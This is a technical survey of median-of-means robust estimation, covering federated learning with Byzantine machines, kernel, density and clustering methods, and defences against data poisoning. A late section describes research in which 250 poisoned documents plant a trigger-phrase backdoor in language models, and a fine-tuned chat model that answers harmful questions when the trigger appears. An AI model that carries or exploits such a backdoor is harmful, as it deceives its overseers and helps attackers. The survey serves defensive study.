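*Robust Mean Estimation under Quantization* (2026) studies how to estimate the mean from data that a device has already rounded to a few possible values. Its theorem covers contamination of up to one-eighth of the data. As with the trimmed mean, the error bound depends on how much the tails contribute to the mean rather than on the centre of a block average's distribution.

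De Juan and Mazuelas' theorem for heavy-tailed data does not cover contamination between 40 and 50 per cent. For normal data, *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* includes this range by letting the attacker alter any number of samples below n/2. It studies the average squared error instead of a bound at a chosen confidence level, and also considers cases where the user knows in advance that the mean lies in a particular set.

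## Vectors and gradients, 2013 to 2026: medians in many dimensions

Vectors have no natural order. For example, (2, 5) is neither larger nor smaller than (3, 1). Training algorithms constantly average vectors, because the gradient of a model with d parameters is a vector of d numbers.

Vectors can be split into blocks and averaged just as numbers can, but taking the median of the K block averages is difficult. In their survey, Lugosi and Mendelson list five definitions of a median for vectors and say it is unclear which suits median-of-means best. In one dimension, all five give the ordinary median.

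### Two medians of the same five points

The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each coordinate separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the given points. (Minimising the total squared distance instead would give the mean.)

Suppose the true mean is (0, 0) and the five block averages are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (100, 100), the last of which is corrupted. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), which equals the true mean. The geometric median is about (0.31, 0.31).

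If we turn the axes by 45 degrees without moving the points, the four clean averages have the new coordinates (±0.71, ±0.71), and the spoiled one is at (141, 0). In order, the first coordinates are −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71 and 141, so their median is 0.71.

| Axes | Error of coordinate-wise median | Error of geometric median | Error of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.44 | 28 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0.44 | 28 |

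Unlike the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median depends on the choice of axes. Each point pulls on the geometric median with the same force at any distance, so moving the spoiled average out to (1000, 1000) would not change the result. Both medians stay finite as long as fewer than half of the blocks are spoiled.

### How the error grows with the dimension

Let tr be the sum of the variances of all d coordinates, and λ the largest variance in any direction. If the coordinates are independent and each has standard deviation σ, then tr = dσ² and λ = σ².

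For the coordinate-wise median to be accurate, all d coordinates have to be accurate at once. Dividing the failure probability δ equally among them takes K = 8 ln(d/δ) blocks and gives an error of at most √(32·tr·ln(d/δ)/n) on clean data. (The survey prints K = 8 ln(1/δ), which is too few for this argument.)

Minsker and, independently, Hsu and Sabato proposed the geometric median of block averages in 2013. Its error is of order √(tr·ln(1/δ)/n), where tr is the trace of the covariance matrix, and the dimension d does not appear inside the logarithm.

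The plain mean of normal data does better than either, with an error of at most

√(tr/n) + √(2λ·ln(1/δ)/n).

Here ln(1/δ) multiplies only the largest variance in any single direction, not the total variance. For vectors, Lugosi and Mendelson call an estimator sub-Gaussian if it achieves a bound of this form. Ignoring constants, the three rates for d = 1,000 independent coordinates and n = 100,000 samples are as follows.

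| Rate | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.37σ | 0.46σ |
| Geometric median | 0.26σ | 0.37σ |
| Sub-Gaussian | 0.11σ | 0.11σ |

Contamination makes the dependence on the dimension worse. Suppose the data are normal, ε is 1 per cent, and each block holds 10 samples. An attacker picks a tenth of the blocks at random and, in each, sets every coordinate of one sample to the same enormous value. This moves the median of each coordinate by 0.044σ, but the shifts add up to 0.044σ√d. The geometric median moves by about 0.035σ√d when d is large. With 10,000 coordinates, the errors are 4.4σ and 3.5σ, and more data do not reduce them.

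An error of this size is avoidable. *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time* (Depersin and Lecué, 2019) cites an earlier algorithm with an error of order σ√ε, which does not depend on d and is the best possible order. The algorithm requires ε below one third and enough samples, and it succeeds with probability at least 9/10.

### The tournament median

Lugosi and Mendelson's tournament median was the first estimator with a sub-Gaussian error for every distribution with a finite covariance. One candidate for the mean, a, defeats another, b, if a is closer than b to more than half of the block averages. A candidate's score is its distance to the furthest point it does not defeat, and the estimator picks the candidate with the lowest score.

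The proof has one difficult step, followed by two easy ones.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean μ defeats every point at distance r or more, for a suitable r. Its score is therefore at most r.
2. The chosen candidate has the lowest score, so its score is at most r too.
3. Two points cannot both defeat each other. At least one of μ and the chosen candidate therefore fails to defeat the other, which puts them within r of each other.

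With K = 200 ln(2/δ) blocks, r is the larger of 960√(tr/n) and 240√(λ·ln(2/δ)/n). These constants were chosen to keep the proof simple. Taken literally, they require about 92 billion samples for an error of 0.1σ in 1,000 dimensions.

Hopkins (2018), in *Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates in Polynomial Time*, gives an equivalent description of the tournament median. Projecting the block averages onto a line gives a set of numbers, which has a median. The tournament median is the point that minimizes the largest distance, over all directions, between its own projection and this median. A different majority of the block averages can be accurate in each direction, whereas the bound for the geometric median requires a single majority to be accurate in every direction at once, which is much less likely in high dimensions.

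The tournament median breaks down only when about half of the blocks are spoiled, but keeping the sub-Gaussian error requires that fewer be spoiled. The proof shows that, on clean data, μ beats any given distant point on at least 70 per cent of the blocks, so an attacker who spoils fewer than 20 per cent of them cannot change the result of any of these matches. At 95 per cent confidence, there are K = 738 blocks, which allows 147 corrupted samples. For a fixed contamination fraction ε, K must exceed 5εn. The contamination term is then of order √(λε), with no factor of d, and the argument covers any ε below 20 per cent.

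### Computing it

Nobody knows a fast way to compute the tournament median. Even checking whether a given point is close to the median in every direction seems to require a search that takes time exponential in d, because a different half of the blocks can matter in each direction.

Hopkins avoided this search with a two-part method that uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

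The first part concerns certificates, which are short algebraic proofs. With high probability, there is one showing that, in every direction, at most a tenth of the K block averages lie more than r beyond μ. In this proof, K/10 minus the number of such averages equals a sum of squares and other nonnegative terms, and this single identity covers all directions.

The second part finds a point close to every point that has such a certificate, including μ. It relies on the fact that two points within r of the median in every direction are at most 2r apart, because both are within r of the same median along the line joining them.

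The resulting error has the same order as the tournament median's. Depersin and Lecué note that Hopkins's paper does not consider contamination but say that its result extends easily to that case. One reason is that changing one block average changes the quantity in the certificate by at most 1. The certificate allows only a tenth of the K blocks to be far away, and some will be far away by chance, so the argument covers fewer than K/10 corrupted samples.

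A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to be practical. Depersin and Lecué put the running time of Hopkins's algorithm on the order of n²⁴ + nd, and n²⁴ is already 10⁷² for 1,000 samples. They put the running time of a faster successor on the order of n⁴ + n²d.

Their own algorithm runs in nearly linear time. It starts from the coordinate-wise median of the block averages and then repeats two steps up to about log d times.

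1. Find the direction in which the block averages lie furthest from the current point, leaving out the most distant tenth. A semidefinite program gives an approximate answer quickly.
2. Move along that direction, using a one-dimensional median to set the distance.

Leaving out a tenth of the averages prevents a few spoiled blocks from determining the direction. The idea comes from the earlier algorithm with σ√ε error, which applied it to single samples. Using blocks raises the probability of success from 9/10 to nearly 1 − exp(−cK) for a constant c.

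The theorem requires the number of blocks, K, to be at least 300 times the number of outliers. Since K cannot exceed the sample size n, the theorem covers at most one corrupted sample in 300. Depersin and Lecué remark that any number of outliers is allowed if constant confidence is enough, but the one-in-300 limit still applies. They did not optimise the constants, and 99 per cent confidence would require more than 828,000 blocks.

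| Estimator | Running time | Corrupted samples for which the sub-Gaussian rate survives |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament median | Exponential in d, by direct search | Fewer than K/5 |
| Hopkins | Polynomial | Fewer than K/10 |
| Depersin and Lecué | Nearly linear | At most K/300 |

These limits come from the proofs, and the algorithms may tolerate more in practice.

Depersin and Lecué assume additive contamination. *Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies* (2025) uses their theorem with the same constants but lets an adversary replace samples. The counting argument also supports replacement, as it does for the earlier estimators.

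### Block averaging as preparation

Depersin and Lecué use block averages without taking the median of them at the end. Other algorithms go further and use averaging only to prepare the data.

Suppose a robust algorithm can handle 1 per cent contamination with an error of some constant times the standard deviation of its input. A dataset has a million samples, of which 100 (0.01 per cent) are corrupted. Averaging groups of 100 samples gives 10,000 averages. At most 100 of these contain a corrupted sample, which is 1 per cent, so the algorithm can handle them. The standard deviation of the clean averages is a tenth of the original, so the final error is a tenth of what it would be if the samples themselves were 1 per cent contaminated.

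In general, averaging samples in groups of about 1/ε turns a small contamination fraction ε into a constant fraction of contaminated group means, and reduces the standard deviation from σ to about σ√ε. An algorithm designed for a single level of contamination therefore achieves the best order of error for every smaller ε.

In September 2026, Iakovidis and Pensia used this step in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* to estimate a mean vector with at most s nonzero coordinates out of d. Estimating each coordinate separately gives an error that grows as √s. Their algorithm instead has an error of order √ε if the variance in every direction is at most 1 and the fourth moments of the coordinates are bounded.

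After the averaging, the algorithm repeatedly looks for a direction with few nonzero coordinates in which the data vary too much. It scores each point by its squared distance from the average in that direction, then deletes high-scoring points at random, each with probability proportional to its score. When it finds no such direction, it returns the average of the remaining points. To increase the confidence level, it repeats the procedure and returns a kind of median, namely one of the resulting averages that is close to at least seven-twelfths of them.

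For small s, the running time grows roughly as d², while existing methods for such general distributions take at least d⁴. With d = 10,000, that is 10⁸ operations compared with at least 10¹⁶, ignoring constants and other factors. However, the method needs on the order of s⁴·ln(d)/ε samples, which is about 9 million for s = 10 and ε = 1 per cent.

Averaging the samples in groups first increases the error when the data are better behaved. For sub-Gaussian data with independent coordinates of equal variance, for example, the best possible error is close to order ε, and averaging in groups of 1/ε would raise the error to order √ε. For such data, Iakovidis and Pensia filter the samples directly, without averaging.

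### Gradients from many machines

In federated learning, the training data stay on many machines, such as phones. A server sends out the current model, each machine returns a gradient computed on its own data, and the server averages the gradients to update the model. A single faulty machine can shift this average by any amount.

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, replaced the average with a geometric median of means. Their faulty machines are Byzantine, which means that they can send anything, know all the data and the server's algorithm, and cooperate with each other. The set of faulty machines can even change from round to round. Let W be the number of machines and q the largest number that can be faulty in one round. In each round, the server

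1. divides the W machines into K groups and averages the gradients within each group;
2. takes the geometric median of the K group averages;
3. updates the model with the result.

The number of groups, K, must satisfy the same majority condition as with corrupted samples. Each of the q faulty machines spoils at most one group, so K must be more than 2q to guarantee that most groups are clean. Chen and colleagues require K to be at least 2(1 + c)q for some constant c > 0, which leaves room for clean groups whose data are unrepresentative by chance.

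To see how the margin affects the error, suppose that all but a share α of the group averages lie within r of the true gradient. Moving a distance t away from the true gradient increases the distance to each of these good averages by at least t − 2r, and reduces the distance to each of the others by at most t. At the geometric median, the total distance cannot be larger than at the true gradient, so (1 − α)(t − 2r) ≤ αt. This gives

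t ≤ 2(1 − α)r/(1 − 2α).

The limit is 3r when a quarter of the groups are bad, and 11r at 45 per cent.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 machines with 1,000 samples each, 50 of the machines are faulty, and the model has 100 parameters. With c = 0.25, the server forms 125 groups of 8 machines. At most 40 per cent of the groups contain a faulty machine, and setting α = 0.45 allows for another 5 per cent to be inaccurate by chance.

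Chen and colleagues prove that the error in the parameters falls to the order of √(dq/n) after about log n rounds. In the example, this is 0.07, compared with 0.01 for the rate without faulty machines, √(d/n). If the share of faulty machines and the number of samples per machine stay fixed, adding machines does not improve the bound, because q grows as fast as n.

The authors suspect that the factor √q may be avoidable. The sub-Gaussian estimators support this for a single gradient, since their error with about 2q groups is of order √((d + q)/n), or 0.012 in the example.

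False gradients in one round also affect the model in the next, so errors in different rounds depend on each other in unknown ways. The proof handles this by showing that most group averages are accurate for all possible parameter values at once. It assumes that the true risk is strongly convex, which rules out neural networks, and that all machines draw their data from the same distribution.

With the plain coordinate-wise median, the server forms no groups and takes the median of each parameter's gradient over all W machines. This is simple and fast, but it can produce an update that matches no machine's gradient. If three honest machines send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so training stops. The geometric median of the same vectors is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is also their mean.

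### Stronger bounds, and attacks on them

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri et al., 2025) compares rules for combining gradients by the largest bias an attacker can cause, relative to the standard deviation of the clean gradients in their most variable direction. For the coordinate-wise median, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and the geometric median, the bound on this bias is of order √d. Modern neural networks often have more than 2³⁰ parameters, for which √d is at least 32,768. As evidence that this weakness matters in practice, the paper cites HiDRA, a recent attack that exploits bounds this loose and seriously damages the trained model.

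Their alternative, RandEigen, has a bias bound that does not grow with d. Like earlier filtering methods, it finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes those far out along it. Earlier methods required the variance of clean gradients in advance and took time at least of order nd², where n is now the number of gradients. RandEigen estimates the direction with a fast randomised method and stops when the variance settles, reducing the time to roughly nd. It was about 15 times faster than earlier filtering with 1,000 dimensions and more than 300 times faster above 8,000.

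Lee and colleagues tested the method against ten poisoning attacks on image classifiers and language models, including HiDRA, and report that the method neutralised all of them. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by at most 2 per cent. The theory covers contamination below 1/12, or 8.3 per cent, although the method also worked at 20 per cent in the tests. Lee and colleagues warn that bounding the bias of each step is not a complete defence, since an attack might achieve its aim through many small shifts.

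Other defences have fared worse. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) found in *XFED* that attackers who do not communicate with each other can get past eight published defences on six benchmark datasets.

Machines that send false gradients can do more harm than machines that compute honest gradients on poisoned data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) proved this for the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on the training data and on new data, in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*. They bounded the gap by how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest sample changes. Their main results concern convex losses and a rule that averages the group of W − q gradients that varies least in its most variable direction.

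If q of the W machines have poisoned data, they add a term of order q/(W − q) to this measure. If they send false gradients instead, the term is of order √(q/(W − 2q)) when q is close to half of W. For 49 bad machines out of 100, the two expressions are about 1 and 5. An attacker who sends false gradients can react to what the honest machines send and make the rule discard half of them, whereas poisoned data are fixed before training starts. The proof that false gradients are worse requires at least a third of the machines to be bad. Below that, Boudou and colleagues have an upper bound of order √(q/(W − q)) for false gradients but no matching lower bound.

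### When honest machines disagree

Median-based rules assume that gradients from honest machines resemble each other. In the example with three machines, the coordinate-wise median failed without any attack because each machine had different data. If one machine holds all the images of one digit, its gradient looks like an outlier, and a robust rule may discard it.

An attacker who can change only labels is also much weaker than one who can send arbitrary gradients. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that the plain mean has an error of the best possible order against this weaker attacker, provided there is a central server and the data differ enough between machines.

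Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extended the comparison to networks with no central server, where each machine combines its model with those of its neighbours. In their opening example, ten machines train a classifier of handwritten digits. Each machine has the images of a single digit, and one machine's labels are false: digit b is labelled 9 − b. They compared a weighted mean with five robust rules, including the trimmed mean, on two networks. The weighted mean remained accurate on both, but on one network the robust rules lost much of their accuracy and did worse than the weighted mean.

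Their theory identifies three situations in which the weighted mean can win if the data differ enough:

- the share of poisoned machines in the whole network is smaller than the largest share among any honest machine's neighbours;
- the honest machines are not all connected to each other once the poisoned ones are removed;
- the honest machines have few links, and some have a high share of poisoned neighbours.

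A robust rule has to withstand the worst neighbourhood, while the weighted mean spreads the influence of each poisoned machine over the whole network.

These results assume a limit on how far a poisoned gradient can lie from the honest average. Peng and colleagues note that false labels satisfy this assumption in softmax regression, the model in their example, but that it fails if attackers can change their data or models in any way they like. A single machine can then again move the mean by any amount.

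## Uses on noisy and poisoned training data, 2018 to 2026

Someone who holds the whole training set, unlike a server that receives only gradients from other machines, can divide the samples into blocks and use median-of-means (MoM) wherever a learning method computes an average. De Juan and Mazuelas name empirical risk minimisation, kernel methods and clustering as areas where this has produced robust alternatives. Most of these applications date from 2018 to 2022 and deal with outliers that were not introduced deliberately.

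### Comparing two datasets

A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity between two samples, which may be numbers, strings or graphs. Averaging k(X, y) over a distribution of X gives a function of y called the distribution's kernel mean embedding. The distance between two embeddings, called the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much their distributions differ. A two-sample test uses this distance to check whether two datasets come from the same distribution.

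The discrepancy also equals the largest difference between the two distributions' averages of f, over all functions f in a class that the kernel defines. *MONK* (Lerasle, Szabó and colleagues, 2018) puts a median inside this definition. The method pairs up the samples of the two datasets and divides the pairs into K blocks. For each f, it averages f(x) − f(y) within each block and takes the median of the K averages. The estimate is the largest median over all f, and with K = 1 it is the ordinary estimate. To search for f, the algorithm finds the block with the median difference, switches to the function that does best on that block, reshuffles and repeats.

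Whether the median helps depends on the kernel, much as it depends on the loss in ERM. The Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, so one outlier can shift an average only slightly. With an unbounded kernel such as (1 + xy)², the similarity of the value 2,000 to itself is about 1.6 × 10¹³, so one such outlier can dominate the average.

In simulations, Lerasle and colleagues drew 200 to 2,000 samples from each of two normal distributions, then set five samples in one dataset to 2,000 and five in the other to 4,000. With a quadratic kernel, these outliers ruined the ordinary estimate but not the median-of-means (MoM) estimate, provided the number of blocks was suitable. With the Gaussian kernel, both methods worked despite the outliers. On clean normal data they were about equally accurate, though MoM was slower.

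Another experiment used two-sample tests on 60-character DNA sequences to distinguish two kinds of boundary between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. All the methods succeeded. The data had no planted outliers, so the experiment shows that the method works on strings but not that it is robust on them. A fast version, which compares samples only within blocks, took 32 seconds with 15 blocks, while the ordinary estimate took 88 seconds.

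The error bound is sub-Gaussian, but it needs many more blocks than the experiments used. If at most (1/2 − s)K pairs are corrupted, where K is the number of blocks and s is a margin, the theorem sets K = 72 ln(1/δ)/s² for confidence 1 − δ. On clean data (s = 1/2), 95 per cent confidence requires 863 blocks. With the five blocks of the main DNA experiment, the guaranteed confidence is less than 2 per cent. The theorem also requires K to be below n/2, which is why Lerasle and colleagues put the breakdown point at 25 per cent.

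### Estimating a density

A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every sample and averages the bumps. Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Kernel Density Estimation with Median-of-Means principle*, compute one estimate for each of K blocks and take the median of the K values at each point x. The area under the resulting curve may not be 1, so they rescale it where necessary.

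Each bump has a limited height, so outliers cannot push the ordinary estimate to infinity if the bump width is fixed. They do add false bumps that make up a share ε of the total area. The median removes these bumps if K is more than twice the number of outliers.

Humbert and colleagues state that their estimator converges as fast as the ordinary one does on clean data. Their bound falls as a power of K·log(n)/n, where K is the number of blocks and n is the size of the dataset, so the claim holds if K stays fixed as n grows. Fixing K also fixes the number of outliers the estimator can tolerate. If outliers make up a constant share ε of the data, K/n has to stay above 2ε and the bound does not approach zero.

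Small blocks also erase real features of the density. If the bumps have a limited width, a block's estimate at x is 0 unless at least one of its samples lies close enough to x. At 5 per cent contamination, blocks can hold at most 9 samples in the worst case. With many blocks of that size, the median is 0 wherever fewer than about 7.4 per cent of the samples fall within range, even if the true density there is positive. Small blocks cause the same bias for skewed losses, because most blocks miss the rare values.

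In the simulations, 1,000 clean samples came from two normal clusters centred at 0 and 6. Outliers made up 5 to 50 per cent of the data and were spread evenly, placed between the clusters, or packed tightly at the centre of one cluster. MoM did well in all these cases. Of the two rival robust methods, one did poorly when the outliers were not spread evenly, and the other failed when they were inside a cluster.

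However, Humbert and colleagues chose K by trying up to 20 values and keeping the one whose estimate was closest to the true density, which a real user does not know. The success at 50 per cent contamination cannot come from a clean majority of blocks, because no choice of K guarantees one at that level. When the outliers were spread evenly, MoM fitted the true density more closely than its rivals but did not detect more anomalies.

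*Median of Forests for Robust Density Estimation* (2025) replaces the bumps with forests of decision trees. It again takes the median at each point and requires more than twice as many subsets as outliers. *Distribution Estimation of Contaminated Data via DNN-based MoM-GANs* (2022) develops the theory of MoM for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial samples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. *Adversarially Robust Topological Inference* (2022) uses MoM to study the shape of data.

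### Clustering

The k-means method looks for a given number of centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from the samples to their nearest centres. A distant outlier can end up with its own centre, which leaves too few for the real clusters.

Brunet-Saumard and colleagues draw blocks with replacement and use them to choose the centres. In each round, the algorithm takes each block separately, assigns its samples to the nearest current centres, recomputes the centres from those samples and adds up the squared distances. It starts the next round with the centres from the block with the median total. At the end, it combines the centres from the last ten rounds.

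The result depends heavily on the starting centres. The usual method, k-means++, picks them one at a time from the data, with probability proportional to a sample's squared distance from the nearest centre already picked, so it favours distant samples. Brunet-Saumard and colleagues instead run k-means++ separately on 250 blocks of 18 samples and start from the centres of the block with the median total.

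The method was tested on three normally distributed clusters of 300 points each, with outliers created by multiplying the coordinates of randomly chosen points by 5 or 20. The table shows the share of clean points assigned to the correct cluster, averaged over 300 runs, before any further clustering steps.

| Starting method | 9 outliers, multiplied by 5 | 27 outliers, multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|
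| Random points | 76% | 75% |
| k-means++ | 91% | 34% |
| k-medians++ (uses plain distance) | 95% | 73% |
| ROBIN (looks for dense regions) | 97% | 74% |
| k-means++ on the median block | 99% | 95% |

In the harder case, k-means++ put all the clean points in a single cluster in nearly every run. If its first centre is a clean point, the 27 outliers account for more than 90 per cent of the total squared distance, so the next centre is almost certain to be one of them.

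About 58 per cent of blocks of 18 points are clean at this level of contamination, so most sets of 250 blocks have a clean majority. The method still failed in some runs, probably because an outlier that has its own centre adds nothing to its block's total. Such a block looks worse than a clean one only because its three clusters must share the two remaining centres.

The theorem covers a simpler estimator, with blocks that do not overlap and an exact minimum instead of repeated rounds. It assumes the clean data are bounded and at most a quarter of the blocks contain outliers. The error bound has a leading constant of 512. If there are c clusters, the number of blocks, K, can grow to the order of c² without changing the order of the error. For ten clusters, that allows about 25 outliers, ignoring constants.

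When the number of outliers is unknown, Brunet-Saumard and colleagues suggest plotting the median total against the block size and stopping where the total jumps. With 20 far outliers among 900 points, this method gave blocks of at most 25 samples. That is consistent with the requirement that a random block have more than a 50% chance of containing no outliers, which allows up to 30 samples.

### Deep networks

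In *DeepMoM*, Huang and Lederer (2021) train neural networks with the kind of comparison Lecué and Lerasle introduced. They average the difference between two networks' losses within each block, and the training algorithm works on the block whose average is the median.

They designed the method for random corruption, such as measurement errors and unreliable sources, which they consider far more common than deliberate attacks. They left deliberate attacks for later work, and their experiments include none. In the simulations, they picked the number of blocks, K, that gave the lowest test error. This favours the method, because the lowest of several measured errors is partly due to luck. If ten values of K were equally good and their measured errors varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best of them would look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average.

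### Average loss in the worst cases

In some uses, such as finance and medicine, rare large losses matter more than the average. Conditional value-at-risk at level α is the average of the largest fraction α of losses. In the example of 15 losses from the start of this report, the worst 20 per cent are 1.8, 1.1 and 1.1, which average 1.33. If an adversary replaces the 1.8 with 900, conditional value-at-risk rises by 299, while the plain average rises by only 60. In general, one huge loss raises conditional value-at-risk 1/α times as much as it raises the plain average.

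To apply MoM, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* uses the fact that conditional value-at-risk is the minimum over t of

t + (1/α) · E[max(loss − t, 0)].

For a given model and threshold t, the estimator caps the excess over t, averages it within each block and takes the median of the block averages. It then minimises over t. If the second moment of the losses is at most M, the contamination term in the error bound is of order √(Mε)/α. With contamination ε = 1 per cent and α = 5 per cent, this term is 2√M, ignoring constants, which is twice the largest root-mean-square loss that the assumption allows.

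The theorem covers only an oblivious attacker, who cannot react to the data, although the abstract describes the contamination as adversarial. The estimator is also theoretical for now. The paper describes it as "not directly implementable in high dimensions", because it relies on tournaments over a grid of candidate models.

They also found a limit on how stable the choice between models can be. For certain heavy-tailed losses, changing a single observation can make ordinary minimisation pick the strictly worse of two models. The probability that a dataset allows this falls only as a power of n, up to logarithmic factors. This result concerns the estimate without medians, and the observation can be genuine.

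### Random errors, higher average error and chosen inputs

How much protection any of these methods offers depends on what is wrong with the data.

- **Random errors** are accidents that nobody arranges to defeat the blocks, so the worst-case bounds are usually pessimistic.
- **Indiscriminate attacks** aim to raise a model's error on most inputs. A bound on the average loss limits this damage directly, although it may be a loose one.
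- **Targeted attacks** change the model's behaviour only on inputs that the attacker chooses. In a backdoor attack, these are inputs that contain a trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

A bound on average risk gives little protection against targeted attacks, because errors on a small set of inputs barely change the average. If a theorem guarantees that a classifier's error rate is within 1 percentage point of the best possible, the classifier could still be wrong on every input in a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data. If the group is one input in a million, such as photographs of one particular person, the guarantee would have to be accurate to 0.0001 percentage points to rule this out. With an error that shrinks as 1/√n, that takes on the order of a trillion samples. Errors on inputs containing a trigger that never occurs in clean data don't affect clean risk, so no bound on clean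 risk can rule out a backdoor, however many samples there are.

### Stealthy attacks in regression

Even indiscriminate attacks can evade a defence that looks for extreme values. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who adds points to a regression model's training data. The attacker knows the clean data and the model but not the defence, and chooses the points by weighing the increase in the model's squared error against the risk of detection. An attacker who can compromise many similar sensors with little extra effort may prefer to alter more points by smaller amounts.

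They report that these attacks got past existing defences, and that some defences left the model worse off than no defence. One defence, TRIM, repeatedly looks for the subset of the data with the lowest loss and trains on it. Another, Proda, is more like MoM. It fits a model to each of many random groups of samples, uses each model to select the points it predicts best, and refits on those. Like MoM, most of the defences need to know the share of poisoned points.

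A simple calculation shows why small changes are hard to stop. Suppose the clean data are normal with standard deviation σ, and an attacker adds the same amount to a random 20 per cent of the values. Most blocks are guaranteed to be clean only if each block holds at most 2 values. For a large dataset, the two estimates shift as follows.

| Added to each poisoned value | Shift of the plain mean | Shift of MoM |
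|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.20σ | 0.19σ |
| 3σ | 0.60σ | 0.47σ |
| 100σ | 20σ | 0.55σ |

MoM prevents nearly all of the damage from the crude attack but almost none from the mild one. The mild attack's 0.19σ error is well within MoM's error bound, so it does not contradict the theory. The mild attack succeeds because a poisoned block with an ordinary average counts towards the median like any other block.

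Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which fits a Bayesian linear regression and rejects points according to how uncertain the model's predictions are. It does not need an estimate of the share of poisoned points. They report that it improves on earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and the number of poisoned points is significant.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

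In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors in language models that they trained from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and twice that amount. Each poisoned document was the beginning of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A model with the backdoor produces gibberish after the trigger and writes normally otherwise.

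The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. At the standard ratio, the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison.

The poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues state that this is 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens that the largest model trained on. If all the training documents were that long on average, the training set would contain n ≈ 155 million documents.

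Based on the number of blocks, this looks like an easy case for MoM. A clean majority requires more than 500 blocks in total, so K = 501 is enough, and each block holds about 309,000 documents. The bound for clean data would then limit the error in the average loss to 0.4 per cent of the standard deviation of a single document's loss.

The clean majority does not help, because the poisoned blocks barely differ from the clean ones. Suppose a poisoned document's loss is 10 units above the average, and the losses of clean documents have a standard deviation of 0.5. One poisoned document raises its block's average loss by 10/309,000, or about 0.00003. Block averages vary by chance by about 0.0009, nearly 30 times as much. Even the plain average over all the documents rises by only 0.000016, so the median has hardly any error to correct.

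Comparing models by their block losses does not help either. A model with the backdoor and an otherwise identical model that ignores the trigger have equal losses on every block without a poisoned document. At least 251 of the 501 blocks contain no poisoned documents, so the median difference is zero and the comparison favors neither model. The backdoored model has the lower loss on the remaining blocks because it has learned to expect gibberish after the trigger.

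Median-block training would also keep using the poisoned documents. If it shuffles the data into 501 blocks at each step, about 197 blocks contain at least one poisoned document. These blocks have ordinary losses, so one of them is the median block about 39 per cent of the time. Over many steps, the model trains on the poisoned documents about as often as on any others.

Judging documents one at a time would be more effective against this attack because random tokens have an unusually high loss, but other backdoors use fluent text. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, on data that included harmful questions with a trigger phrase, followed by harmful answers. The model learned to answer harmful questions when they contained the trigger and refuse them otherwise. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples,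 even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The models behaved normally without the trigger, and their results on standard ability tests changed little.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that chat models usually receive. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened slowly as training continued on clean text.

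Attackers can also poison human preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during further training. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 backdoor attack of this kind. Developers could in principle apply MoM here, since training a reward model also minimises an average loss, and a mislabelled comparison can have a large loss. But if the false choices all involve a trigger, the same difficulty arises as with the 250 documents. None of the MoM methods described above trains a reward model or a language model.

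### One model per partition

Another defense uses blocks to protect individual predictions. The defender divides the training data into K parts, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote on every new input, which may contain a trigger. If the possible answers are 0 and 1 and K is odd, the majority vote is the median of the K answers. The method then takes a median, as MoM does, but of answers to one input instead of block losses.

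Suppose 100 models classify an image, and 70 vote for "cat", 20 for "dog" and 10 for other labels. Each poisoned sample an attacker adds goes to one model's part of the training data, so it can change only that model's vote and narrow the lead of 50 by at most 2. After 24 changed votes, "cat" still leads "dog" by at least 46 to 44, so the prediction stays the same whatever 24 samples the attacker adds. If the attacker replaces samples instead, each replacement can affect two parts, one that loses a sample and one that gains one, so the certificate covers 12 replacements.

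This argument requires that each sample's content alone determine its part. Otherwise, adding one sample could move others between parts and change many models at once. The argument needs no assumption about the poisoned samples' losses or gradients, because it counts any model as corrupted if its part contains a poisoned sample.

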